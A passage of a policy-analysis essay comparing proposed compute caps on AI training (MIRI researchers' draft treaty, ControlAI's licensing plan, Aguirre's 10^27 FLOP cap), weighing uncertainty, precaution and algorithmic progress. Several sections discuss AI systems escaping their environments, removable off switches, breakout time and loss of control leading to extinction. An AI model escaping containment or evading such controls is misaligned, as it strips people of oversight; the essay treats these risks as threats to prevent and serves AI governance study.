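That assumes the site runs at full speed the whole time. At the working speed the MIRI researchers assume for an H100, such a site would hold about 100 H100s, six times as many as the researchers would allow outside monitored facilities.

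A licensed site could be much larger, which would almost eliminate the delay. At the speed Lee estimated, Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 15 hours. Miotti therefore told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that he also wants to limit the total computing power of any single data centre. Anyone who broke the rules would then have to smuggle in more chips and would still need years to train a forbidden model. He called the limit "pretty high" but gave no figure, so it is unclear how many existing data centres would exceed it.

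Miotti also described a trigger based on capability. Governments would test AI systems on work that people do remotely by computer. A model that outperformed those people would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute its training had used. The test would catch a sudden improvement in training methods, but only after someone had built a model with them. Governments would first have to develop the test, which Miotti expected to be imperfect at the start.

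Miotti also predicts that most human labour will be automated during the 20 years, even without superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the test. He considers an AI with a person's general abilities already dangerous, because it could do AI research. Most of the automation would therefore have to come from specialised systems, or from general ones that a regulator had chosen to license.

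### The bans that apply at any size

In a brief, ControlAI asks British lawmakers to ban four kinds of AI outright, even in models below the compute thresholds. The list follows the plan's conditions, but the wording differs in ways that would matter in court. The brief forbids AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The plan applies this ban only to systems that humans didn't write directly. The word "particularly" merely emphasizes those systems, so the brief's ban, read literally, would also cover handwritten AI programs, which ControlAI had told a critic it would leave alone.

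The general version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written for use in any country, has the same compute thresholds as the British version but a stricter rule on breakouts. It requires that AI systems be unable to escape their environments, whereas the British version only prohibits them from escaping. A regulator using the stricter rule could act before a system escaped, but it would need a reliable way to test whether the system could. The general version also adds penalties that would let the regulator revoke a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

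In both versions, a board within the regulator would set and revise the thresholds and could order a model's shutdown. A national board could lower the 10^25 threshold much faster than the United States and China could agree to change the one in the MIRI researchers' draft. The board could also raise the threshold under pressure from industry. One critic of "A Narrow Path" doubted that Chinese regulators could stay independent of the ruling party and of local officials who want AI companies to grow.

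How much training ControlAI's proposal would stop depends on how the regulator decides licence applications. Refusing them all would cap training at 10^25 FLOP, half the size of GPT-4's training run, while approving them all would mean that no run is stopped because of its size.

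## Why does the tool-AI plan set its cap a thousand times higher?

Aguirre's plan also uses licences, but it puts a true cap above them. "Keep the Future Human", his March 2025 essay, would forbid training any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap in the MIRI researchers' draft. Six months earlier, *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) had used 10^26 as an example. He can accept a higher cap than the MIRI researchers because he needs it only to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and he leaves human-level AI to licences, safety rules and the threat of lawsuits.

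### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre reads the letters of "AGI" as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the most serious risks come from systems that are strong in all three. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* say a system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks, or take actions with real consequences, without much human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It has strong generality if it can do many kinds of work that nobody specifically trained it for, as GPT-4 can. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best, as AlphaFold does with proteins.

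Each of those examples is strong in only one property, so Aguirre counts them all as tool AI, his term for AI that people can control and use. He would also allow systems strong in two, such as an expert-level model that answers questions on any subject but takes no action. He expects these systems to need much more supervision.

*Keep the Future Human* leaves tool AI outside its ban because, it argues, tool AI can provide most of what people want from AI. Its chapter *Engineering the future* says medicine doesn't need a server farm of artificial geniuses, because human researchers could work much faster with better tools. Some of those tools need very little compute. The paper estimates that AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, an amount that even the MIRI researchers would leave unsupervised. It accepts that some cures would come later without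 AGI and calls this "a real cost". But it argues that people could still build AGI once they had a safe way to do it, and that they might never recover from building it too soon.

Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to keep out of a system. A developer can often turn a model that only answers questions into one that acts by adding a program that feeds each answer back into the next prompt. Aguirre acknowledges that a very general and capable model may be hard to keep passive, so in his appendixes he counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. Under that definition, an expert-level chatbot might be strong in all three properties even if its maker sold it only to answer questions.

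### What the cap is for

Aguirre's aim is wider than that of the MIRI researchers, who want to prevent only superintelligence. He wants to prohibit both superintelligence, which he defines as AI that outperforms the combined expertise of humanity, and "full AGI", which can do roughly all human intellectual work on its own, at or above expert level. He would object to full AGI even if it could never improve itself, because he expects companies to replace workers with it and governments to fight over it. He would therefore have reasons to forbid some training runs that could never lead to superintelligence.

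A plan with a wider aim would normally need a lower cap. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI "unless it is quite low". The MIRI researchers, who also want to stop short of AGI, chose a low cap. Aguirre instead uses a compute cap against superintelligence and other rules for AGI. He thinks an outright ban needs limits that are as clear and easy to verify as possible, and a compute cap can meet that need for superintelligence. AGI is harder to define, so he would leave it to regulators and courts, who can judge each system separately.

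### The limits and the reasons for them

Aguirre proposes two starting limits, which governments could adjust later. One is 10^27 FLOP for all the compute that goes into anything a model produces. The other is 10^20 FLOP per second for inference (running a trained model). Developers would have to report any model that exceeded a hundredth of either limit.

He says little about why he chose these figures. He calls compute a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, but one that inspectors can measure. In a footnote, he says only that 10^27 is more than anyone had yet used to train an AI system, and that a larger or smaller number might later be justified.

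Aguirre argues more broadly that developers should stop close to the systems they already have. Once a company has spent heavily on a powerful system, it will be under great pressure to use it, and others may try to steal it. After the system has spread, nobody can easily withdraw it. He therefore considers it dangerous to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is safe.

The cap is no longer far above the largest models. It is twice Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. More recently, Parekh (2026), in the October newsletter post *AI*, repeated a New York Times figure of "nearly an octillion" (10^27) calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh adds that this is fifty million times the 18 quintillion calculations used for the first GPT model, or about 9 × 10^26. The figure is rounded and second-hand, but if it is roughly right, OpenAI came within about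 10% of the cap a year and a half after Aguirre proposed it.

Companies also have enough chips to exceed the cap. By Lee's estimate, Microsoft's site in Atlanta could complete a run at the cap of 10^27 FLOP in about two months. Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to have enough computing power for more than 225 runs of GPT-4's size every month by the end of 2027, so it could reach the cap in about a week.

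A cap this high is also easier to enforce. Aguirre would require remote controls on any closely connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, which he equates to about 1,000 H100s, or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips at a cost of some $5 million. An outside "governor" would have to keep giving the chips permission to compute. A cluster just below that size would escape the controls, but to reach the cap it would need:

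10^27 ÷ 10^18 = 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years

The equivalent time under the MIRI researchers' draft is two years. Aguirre expects verification to need only a handful of large companies to cooperate.

### How the accounting tightens the limit

In practice, a new training run would often have to be smaller than 10^27 FLOP, because Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed what the model produces, including data preparation and fine-tuning. If an older model wrote some of the training data, the compute used to train that model counts too.

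Suppose a company has a model of Grok 4's size, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The company spends 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP having this model write practice problems with answers. It then trains a new model on them, using another 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the usual count, the new model has used half the permitted compute. By Aguirre's count, the total is:

(5 + 0.5 + 5) × 10^26 = 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP

This exceeds the cap. To comply, the company would have to keep the new run below 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than it used to train the older model. GPT-6 Astra would also exceed the cap if older models and data preparation added just over a tenth to the reported figure.

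The accounting matters more when models grow slowly. If each generation is trained on data from the one before and uses five times as much compute, all earlier generations together add only about a quarter to the newest run's total, so that run could use about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. But if a company keeps training models of the same size, each on data from the last, the total grows with every new model. A cap would make this second pattern more likely, since companies could no longer make their models much bigger.

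The compute tally stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material, and it excludes compute used on trial models that people reviewed and discarded. So a company could use well over 10^27 FLOP on experiments and still release a legal model.

Aguirre expects compute to be easy to audit once good rules exist, but his own rules would be hard to apply. Read literally, they could require a developer to account for every AI-written web page in its training data, unless someone had substantially rewritten the page or there was a clear reason to think it made no difference.

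The rules also restrict a design that Aguirre recommends, in which several models work together in ways people can follow. The cap covers everything that goes into an answer, so a company could not combine three models trained separately with 4 × 10^26 FLOP each. The appendixes instead apply the cap to each model's training, which might allow the combination. Despite these problems, Aguirre does address whether to add together the compute from successive runs, which the MIRI researchers' draft leaves open.

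### How the line moved between versions

Aguirre has used a higher number in each version of the essay.

| Version | Training limit (FLOP) | Inference limit (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Left open; 10^25 in a footnote | Left open; 10^16 in a footnote |
| September 2024 | 10^26 | 10^16 |
| March 2025 | 10^27 | 10^20 |

The 2023 footnote gives 10^25 FLOP only as an illustration, which a high-end gaming graphics card would take more than a thousand years to reach. Counting from that figure, Aguirre's training limit rose a hundredfold by March 2025, while the compute used for the largest models rose roughly tenfold, at Epoch AI's growth rate of fivefold a year. Grok 4's training compute was five times the 2024 limit but only half the 2025 one.

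The figure of 10^27 FLOP reflects how far companies had got by early 2025, rather than any finding about where danger begins. Anyone who wants to stop near the largest existing systems will name a higher number the longer they wait, and Aguirre can fairly reply that he asked companies to stop in 2023. In the 2024 version, he did suggest where danger begins, writing that about 10^25 FLOP "may signify the threshold between human-competitive and super-human capability". Companies have since gone far beyond that amount without producing a superintelligence.

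The inference limit rose by a factor of ten thousand, which weakened one of the original reasons for having it. Aguirre had argued that people can't supervise a system that runs much faster than they do. In 2024 he cited a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations for each token that GPT-4 produced, and estimated that about seven tokens a second would keep pace with human thought. That comes to about 4 × 10^15 operations per second, so a limit of 10^16 would have held such a model to roughly human speed.

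At 10^20 operations per second, the same model could produce about 180,000 tokens a second, equivalent to 25,000 people thinking at once. Newer models may need more operations per token and so produce fewer. The limit would still rule out some of the largest systems people have imagined. Aguirre cites the "country" of geniuses described by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and takes it to number a million. A million copies of GPT-4 working together at human speed would exceed the limit about forty times over.

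### The rules beneath the cap

Below the cap, Aguirre's licensing rules depend on how many of three properties a system is strong in, not on its size. Developers could freely train a system that was strong in one or none. For a system strong in two, they would have to register with a national authority. For a system strong in all three, the authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began. Before releasing it, the developer would also have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level and build in an off switch that nobody could remove. These rules would still apply if better methods let someone train an AGI with far less compute than the cap allows.

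Aguirre's prohibition on full AGI therefore has an exception for developers who can prove that their AGI is controllable. But he says that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI reliably loyal to people, and that mathematical proofs of safety currently work only for short programs and simple properties. Until that changes, a strict regulator would have to refuse every release of a full AGI.

Under the licensing rules in the appendixes, the developer of an AGI needs an approved plan before training but has to give the guarantee only before release. A company could therefore build the system before finding out whether it was safe, which is what Aguirre warns against. His main chapter says that developers of the most dangerous systems should give guarantees before development. This stricter rule fits his argument better, particularly with a cap as high as 10^27.

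New regulators take years to set up, so Aguirre would start by changing the law on liability. Companies that built or ran a system strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a dangerous project to stop. He hopes companies would then avoid building AGI until they could control it. He doesn't think liability is enough in the long run, and it could do little to deter companies from risking a disaster after which nobody could sue.

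The plan also exempts small models from the stricter liability if the developer can show that they used less than a set amount of compute. That amount would be at most a tenth of the caps, or 10^26 FLOP for training. An efficient developer could build a dangerous system within it. The licensing rules would still cover that system, but only if the regulator recognised what it was.

Aguirre also favors a lighter approach because he considers it more politically feasible. He says he would endorse ControlAI's "A Narrow Path" too, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. His plan could begin before any treaty existed, with the American government asking companies to stop training above the cap. The United States could lift this pause if other countries refused to follow.

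### What could still go wrong under the limits

Aguirre says his limits might still allow "some powerful and dangerous systems" and would only "likely" prevent a runaway to superintelligence. His essay's answer to whether people could manage powerful tool AI is "a clear…maybe". Criminals might use tool AI to design chemical weapons or run convincing scams, and many people could lose their jobs.

He thinks these dangers are probably manageable as long as tool AI stays about as capable as the best systems of early 2025. The cap alone would not keep it there, because it was above every system of that time. An international agency could lower the limits as training methods improved, or raise them if it had something close to proof that larger systems would be safe.

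In the comparison below, ControlAI's figure is a licensing threshold, not a cap.

| | MIRI researchers | ControlAI | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe to build | Prevent superintelligence | Prevent full AGI and superintelligence |
| Training limit | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^27 FLOP |
| Ratio to Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 1/500 | 1/50 | 2 |
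| Ratio to GPT-6 Astra (about 9 × 10^26 FLOP) | 1/900 | 1/90 | 1.1 |
| Inference limit | No speed limit; monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s | No speed limit per model; licence for sites above 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |
| Research limits | Ban on much research into better training methods | Ban on using AI to improve AI | No general ban; Aguirre suggests forbidding self-improving and self-replicating systems |
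| Duration | No end date; perhaps decades | At least 20 years | Until countries agree to lift the cap |
| Main reason for the number | Nobody knows the dangerous level, and a cap set too low is easier to correct | Same level as the European Union's threshold | Above any system trained by March 2025 |

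## Does not knowing where superintelligence begins justify a cap below existing models?

Of the three plans, the MIRI researchers' draft relies most on the argument that nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI's post explaining the draft's numbers, compares AI development to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance and says the right decision is to "slam on the brakes". The researchers therefore want a cap far below today's largest models, even though they believe those models aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

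The comparison doesn't obviously justify the cap. Braking stops a car where it is, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would take training back to 1/500 of the compute used for Grok 4.

### Why not set the cap at the best guess?

Suppose a training run would produce a superintelligence if it used a certain amount of compute. As the MIRI researchers argue, setting the cap above that amount could be fatal and irreversible, while a cap set too low can be raised later.

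A regulator who accepts this should set the cap near the bottom of the range of plausible danger levels, just as engineers set a bridge's load limit well below the weight they expect would break it. If the regulator's best guess of the danger level is as likely to be too high as too low, a cap set at that guess has an even chance of permitting a catastrophe.

How far down depends on what the cap costs. The regulator's task is to choose the cap K that minimises:

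cost(K) + loss × P(danger level below K)

Here cost(K) is the value of the AI that the cap forbids, so it shrinks as the cap rises. The loss is the harm a superintelligence would do. P is the probability that the danger level lies below the cap, so it grows as the cap rises. The formula assumes that someone will train right up to the cap, which seems reasonable given how quickly companies have scaled up.

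MIRI accepts that both the benefits of advanced AI and the risk of catastrophe matter. Its stated goal is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially adding to catastrophic risk, and it says that too low a threshold would leave "a huge amount of value on the table".

The size of the loss is disputed because a superintelligence might not turn out badly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the same MIRI team, says that if someone builds a superintelligence soon, the default outcome is loss of control over AI, which would likely lead to extinction. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. Someone who agrees with those experts should count only about a tenth of the full loss.

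### An example with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose a regulator thinks the danger level is equally likely to be above or below 10^29 FLOP, which is 200 times the compute used for Grok 4. If the regulator's uncertainty follows a bell curve when measured in powers of ten, with a standard deviation of two, the regulator gives about a two-thirds chance that the danger level is between 10^27 and 10^31 FLOP.

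To limit the risk to 1%, the regulator needs the point on the curve with only 1% of the probability below it. On any bell curve, that point is 2.33 standard deviations below the middle:

29 − (2.33 × 2) ≈ 24.3, and 10^24.3 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The table gives the caps for other levels of risk, and for a regulator with the same best guess but half the uncertainty.

| Risk the regulator tolerates | Cap with a deviation of two powers of ten (FLOP) | Cap with a deviation of one (FLOP) |
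|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10^29 | 10^29 |
| 10% | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^27 |
| 1% | 2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 0.1% | 7 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^25 |

With a deviation of two, a regulator who expects danger to begin far beyond any existing model could still choose a cap close to the MIRI researchers' 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.6%. So setting a cap far below what one thinks is probably safe isn't absurd in principle.

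But the result is very sensitive to how uncertain the regulator is. Halving the deviation raises the 1% cap more than two hundredfold, even if the best guess stays the same. The regulator would therefore have to know quite precisely how uncertain to be. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a debate about protecting AI systems that might be able to suffer. A precautionary rule applies only above a certain probability, and people who can't tell whether the probability is that high can't apply the rule with confidence.

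A deviation of two powers of ten is at least plausible. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose middle estimates for when AI could automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's size in 2025, they would reach about 6 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 2 × 10^32 in 2033. Those figures are three and a half powers of ten apart, and each forecaster is also unsure of their own date. This is only a rough guide, since automating research isn't the same as superintelligence and the growth may not last. One commenter on MIRI's post thought that a much lower figure, 10^20 FLOP, might be enough for a superintelligence. A single H100 chip could do that much computation in little more than a day.

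This range is hard to narrow by experiment. "Scaling laws" predict from a model's training compute how well it will guess the next piece of text. MIRI points out that a good score on that task doesn't correspond in any fixed way to real abilities, so a forecaster would also need to link the score to whatever ability is dangerous. The laws also assume that training methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. Even for milder rules, there is no agreed method. Hung, Trager and Perset (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about 98 statements on thresholds that could trigger risk assessments or safety measures, because it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

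The formula ties the tolerated risk to the stakes, so the regulator need not choose it arbitrarily. Suppose that each tenfold rise in the cap brings one unit of benefit and that a superintelligence would do 100 units of harm. With a deviation of two, raising the cap from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP adds about half a percentage point of risk, or half a unit of expected harm, which is less than the benefit. Raising it again to 10^25 adds about 1.7 points, or 1.7 units of expected harm, so the regulator should stop at 10^24. If a superintelligence would do 1,000 units of harm, the regulator should stop at 10^22. Two people could therefore want caps a hundredfold apart if one thinks a superintelligence is certain to be catastrophic and the other thinks it has only a 10% chance of being so, even if they agree about everything else.

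### The evidence from completed runs

The regulator in the example also knows that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that the result was not a superintelligence.

On the regulator's original estimate, there was a 12.5% chance that the danger level was below 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 rules that out, at least for the methods xAI used. The regulator has to remove that 12.5% and scale up the remaining 87.5% so that it adds to one. For any cap above Grok 4's size, the new risk is:

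(old risk − 0.125) ÷ 0.875

The cap for a 1% risk then rises from 2 × 10^24 to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the largest training run with a published compute estimate. Tolerating only a 0.1% risk lowers the cap only slightly, to 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is a serious objection to using uncertainty alone to defend a cap of 10^24 FLOP. For any cap below 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the probability in the formula is now zero, so multiplying it by the loss gives zero even if the loss is human extinction. Lowering the cap from Grok 4's training compute to 10^24 FLOP would give up the benefits of the forbidden models without removing any of the risk in the example.

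MIRI describes even 10^24 FLOP as a "gamble", because that much compute might be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available before the agreement. But by the draft's own count, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that by mid-2025, taking the same risk each time.

One reader of the draft used similar evidence to criticise its limit of sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. The reader calculated that such a cluster would need almost 2,000 years to repeat a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The reader suggested allowing about 64 chips, which would still need 50 years to match the largest models even if training methods became ten times better. A member of the MIRI team replied that they disagreed mainly because the reader started from 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the draft from 10^24.

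However, completed runs don't justify much larger ones. Suppose the regulator repeats the calculation after every uneventful run. If OpenAI really trained GPT-6 Astra with about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, the 1% cap rises again, to about 1.1 × 10^27. Companies could then train at that size, and if nothing went wrong, the cap would rise once more. Each step carries only a 1% risk, but after 69 steps the total risk passes 50%. A regulator who wants to keep the overall risk at 1% has to set the cap a little above the largest completed run and leave it there. This reasoning supports a cap close to Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP.

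### Reasons to go lower anyway

Defending a much lower cap requires either a reason to give less weight to the evidence from completed runs or an argument that doesn't depend on the danger level being unknown. The MIRI researchers offer arguments of both kinds.

The plans' best reason for a cap below existing models is that training methods improve. Grok 4 shows only that 5 × 10^26 FLOP wasn't enough to produce superintelligence with the methods of 2025. If methods become ten times more efficient, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could produce a similar model, and a run of 5 × 10^26 could produce one more capable than any that exists. Better methods reduce the compute needed for superintelligence, so such a low cap could make sense. MIRI expected one or two years to pass before its agreement took effect, and methods could improve in that time.

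Even if everyone knew exactly where danger began with today's methods, a lasting cap would have to be lower to allow for better methods. The example's 1% cap would fall from 6 × 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP if methods became about 600 times more efficient. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, that would take nearly six years, though MIRI thinks the recent pace is much faster.

Another reply, which does concern uncertainty, is that existing models may have abilities nobody has discovered yet. MIRI lists several reasons why tests may understate what a model can do: testers may not know how to get the best from it, the tests may not resemble real use, and few tests cover how a model behaves as part of a larger system. A model that looks harmless today could become dangerous when someone finds a better way to use it.

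Suppose the example also includes a one-in-ten chance that a run past the danger level would have gone unnoticed. The 1% cap then falls from 6 × 10^26 to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still 200 times the MIRI researchers' number. But the 0.1% cap falls to about 2 × 10^24, so for a regulator that strict, even a modest doubt about the tests restores almost all of the case for a low cap.

That version of the example also implies about a 1.4% chance that the danger level is already below the size of Grok 4. A regulator who won't accept a 0.1% risk from new training should be more worried about the models already in use, yet the draft would let people keep using them.

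The MIRI researchers have a separate reason for a low cap, which is to lengthen breakout time, the time a country would need to build a superintelligence after abandoning the rules. Even if everyone knew that danger began at exactly 10^29 FLOP, a cap of 9 × 10^28 would be a bad idea, because a country that had trained at the cap would be only a small step from superintelligence. A lower cap would leave it with more to build and learn.

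That advantage is limited as long as existing AI chips remain in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them there might make breakout time too short, and say they are relying on strong verification and the will to enforce the rules. Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month, by Lee's estimate of the site's speed. A government that seized such a site could do the same, whether the cap had been 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP.

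Finally, the first dangerous system might arrive without warning, because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues use this point to answer people who would rather pause later. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which would need more intrusive inspections.

Not knowing where superintelligence begins is a good argument against larger training runs. It supports a cap below sizes that companies have already reached only if better methods or hidden abilities have made those sizes dangerous.

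The possibility of no warning matters more when choosing between a ban now and the power to impose one later. The legal article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, that could mean tracking chips and setting up inspections now, while training continues. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls such preparation an "Off Switch" and argues that it should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need for a halt yet. But an option is useful only if someone can tell when to use it. People who expect visible warning signs have good reason to build the switch and wait, but the MIRI researchers don't expect to be able to rely on such signs.

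### What keeps the cap above zero?

An argument that multiplies a very large loss by a small probability can justify almost anything. If the regulator in the original example tolerated a risk of only one in a million, the cap would be about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 would pass that in about nine hours, so the rule would forbid training a model overnight on a single chip.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI come close to raising this difficulty themselves when they argue that accepting a 10% chance of extinction is out of line with how society treats other dangers, since industries such as nuclear power guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. Applying a risk of a few hundredths of a percent to the original example would give a cap only slightly above 10^22 FLOP. Their draft allows training at that size with approval.

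Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this problem for decades under the name of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes one use of the principle as a guide to rational choice when people can't attach probabilities to the outcomes. Someone choosing a compute cap is in much the same position. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* connects the principle with a tradition in decision theory whose motto is "Live to fight another day" and whose rules prioritize avoiding the worst outcome.

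The usual objection is that every choice has a worst outcome. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) called the strong form of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing", because it forbids both action and inaction when both carry risks. A low AI cap might delay a medicine that would have saved many lives, or countries might go to war over enforcing it. Such a war could also be catastrophic, so someone who looks only at worst cases can't choose between a cap and no cap.

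Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defended special precautions against catastrophes, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss should count, even when it is unlikely. He also thought that politicians delay too long when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits come much later. Both points help the MIRI researchers, because they are reasons to suspect that governments left to themselves would set a cap too high.

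Neither point gives a number, and neither does the wider literature. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of extinction from AI could in theory call for precautionary regulation, because scientists still disagree about that threat. It treats as further questions whether the precautionary principle requires regulation or merely justifies it, and how much weight costs and benefits should have. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that it makes sense to rank precautionary principles from weak to strong. If that is right, calling a cap "precautionary" does little to establish how low it should be.

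Philosophers have proposed a limit on precaution that would at least rule out a cap of zero. Jeroen Hopster writes that an imagined disaster should be minimally plausible before anyone takes precautions against it. Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Stephen Gardiner would restrict the precautionary principle to "realistic outcomes". Others borrow the legal idea that trifles can be ignored. Under this requirement, before banning training runs of a given size, a regulator would need some positive reason to think one could produce a superintelligence, not just a lack of proof that it couldn't.

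Scher and colleagues apply a test of this kind when they leave runs below 10^22 FLOP alone. One of their reasons is that models of that size have so far seemed harmless, and critics cite the same sort of evidence from completed runs at 5 × 10^26. The researchers can fairly answer that people have had longer to explore small models, and that methods would have to improve much more before a small run became dangerous. But this answer relies on judgements about testing and future methods, rather than on the mere fact that the danger level is unknown.

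Practical limits also keep the cap from being set lower. MIRI doesn't want thresholds so low that they interfere with ordinary computing. The commenter who thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence argued that governments couldn't enforce a cap there and should build a plan that doesn't depend on one.

The biggest weakness in the argument for a low cap may be its assumption that governments can later undo the harm of excessive caution. This is only partly true. People die while they wait for treatments, and civilisation stays exposed to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on the subject in a personal capacity, uses an illustrative figure of 0.1% a year for the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. At that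 rate, if tightening a cap cut the risk it leaves from 1% to 0.1%, a nine-year delay to safe superintelligence would cancel the benefit. This assumes that a superintelligence would remove the other dangers completely, which is optimistic, and that the stricter cap would cause such a delay, which it might not.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a harsher calculation in 2026, which Carlsmith discusses. Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive today, who might live much longer if a safe superintelligence helped them but could die before it arrives. He found that even an ideal slowdown should generally last a few years at most, including when the starting risk from superintelligence was as high as 99%. The result depends mainly on how quickly waiting reduces that risk.

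Carlsmith thinks this leaves out too much, because future generations also have an interest in humanity's survival. He gives them more weight, and so expects restraint to be worthwhile for at least a few years and perhaps much longer, since early safety research could easily reduce the danger by more than 0.1 percentage points a year. He objects to advocates who support restraint even when the risk from AI is 1% or less, or who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before lifting it, without asking how much each extra year would reduce the danger.

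## How fast does algorithmic progress use up the safety margin?

Better training methods are the best argument for a cap below existing models, but they also mean that no fixed cap stays strict for long. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better on benchmarks than Qwen2.5-72B with only about a tenth of the training compute. The MIRI researchers' cap of 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden the older model, which used roughly 8 × 10^24, but allowed the newer one, which used 7.8 × 10^23.

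Developers get such savings from more efficient model designs, cleaner training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. In an early example of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers often express the effect of all these methods as:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

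If training methods become three times as efficient, a run at the 10^24 FLOP cap produces a model that would previously have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Why the estimates differ

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They started from a formula that predicts how badly a model guesses the next token:

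error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and his co-authors assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year, so they replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially. Using models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. After an update to the data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The estimate leaves out post-training.

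Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one capability score and modelled it as:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a model's training methods. The estimate of k comes from just 12 of Meta's Llama models and was used to work out b for the others. The main result is about sixfold progress a year, with a range from 2 to 50 depending on the model family. The range is wide because a small change in k has a large effect on the result. When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so even a modest improvement in methods counts as a huge saving in compute.

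MIRI's much higher figures come from a simpler method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the post took the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median result was that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold each year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The post's overall judgement was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

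Results for single scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic commenting on the full post thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable, and added that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. But the critic thought threefold was too low for this kind of progress, and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year.

MIRI's post measures "catch-up", or how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be fast because the best existing models can write training data for smaller ones, and because developers know that the capability is achievable. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes distilled models as far as possible, because it estimates the gain that better methods add to a model's own training compute. That gain is closer to the rate at which methods advance the frontier.

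Newer estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress still vary widely. A 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older range of 2 to 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three estimates of between three- and fourfold, one of them based on falling prices for using AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives the range as 3 to 60. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds that sources differ by a factor of ten.

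### How many years a margin lasts

Each year, progress divides the gap between a capped run and a larger one by the same factor. The time until the gap closes is therefore:

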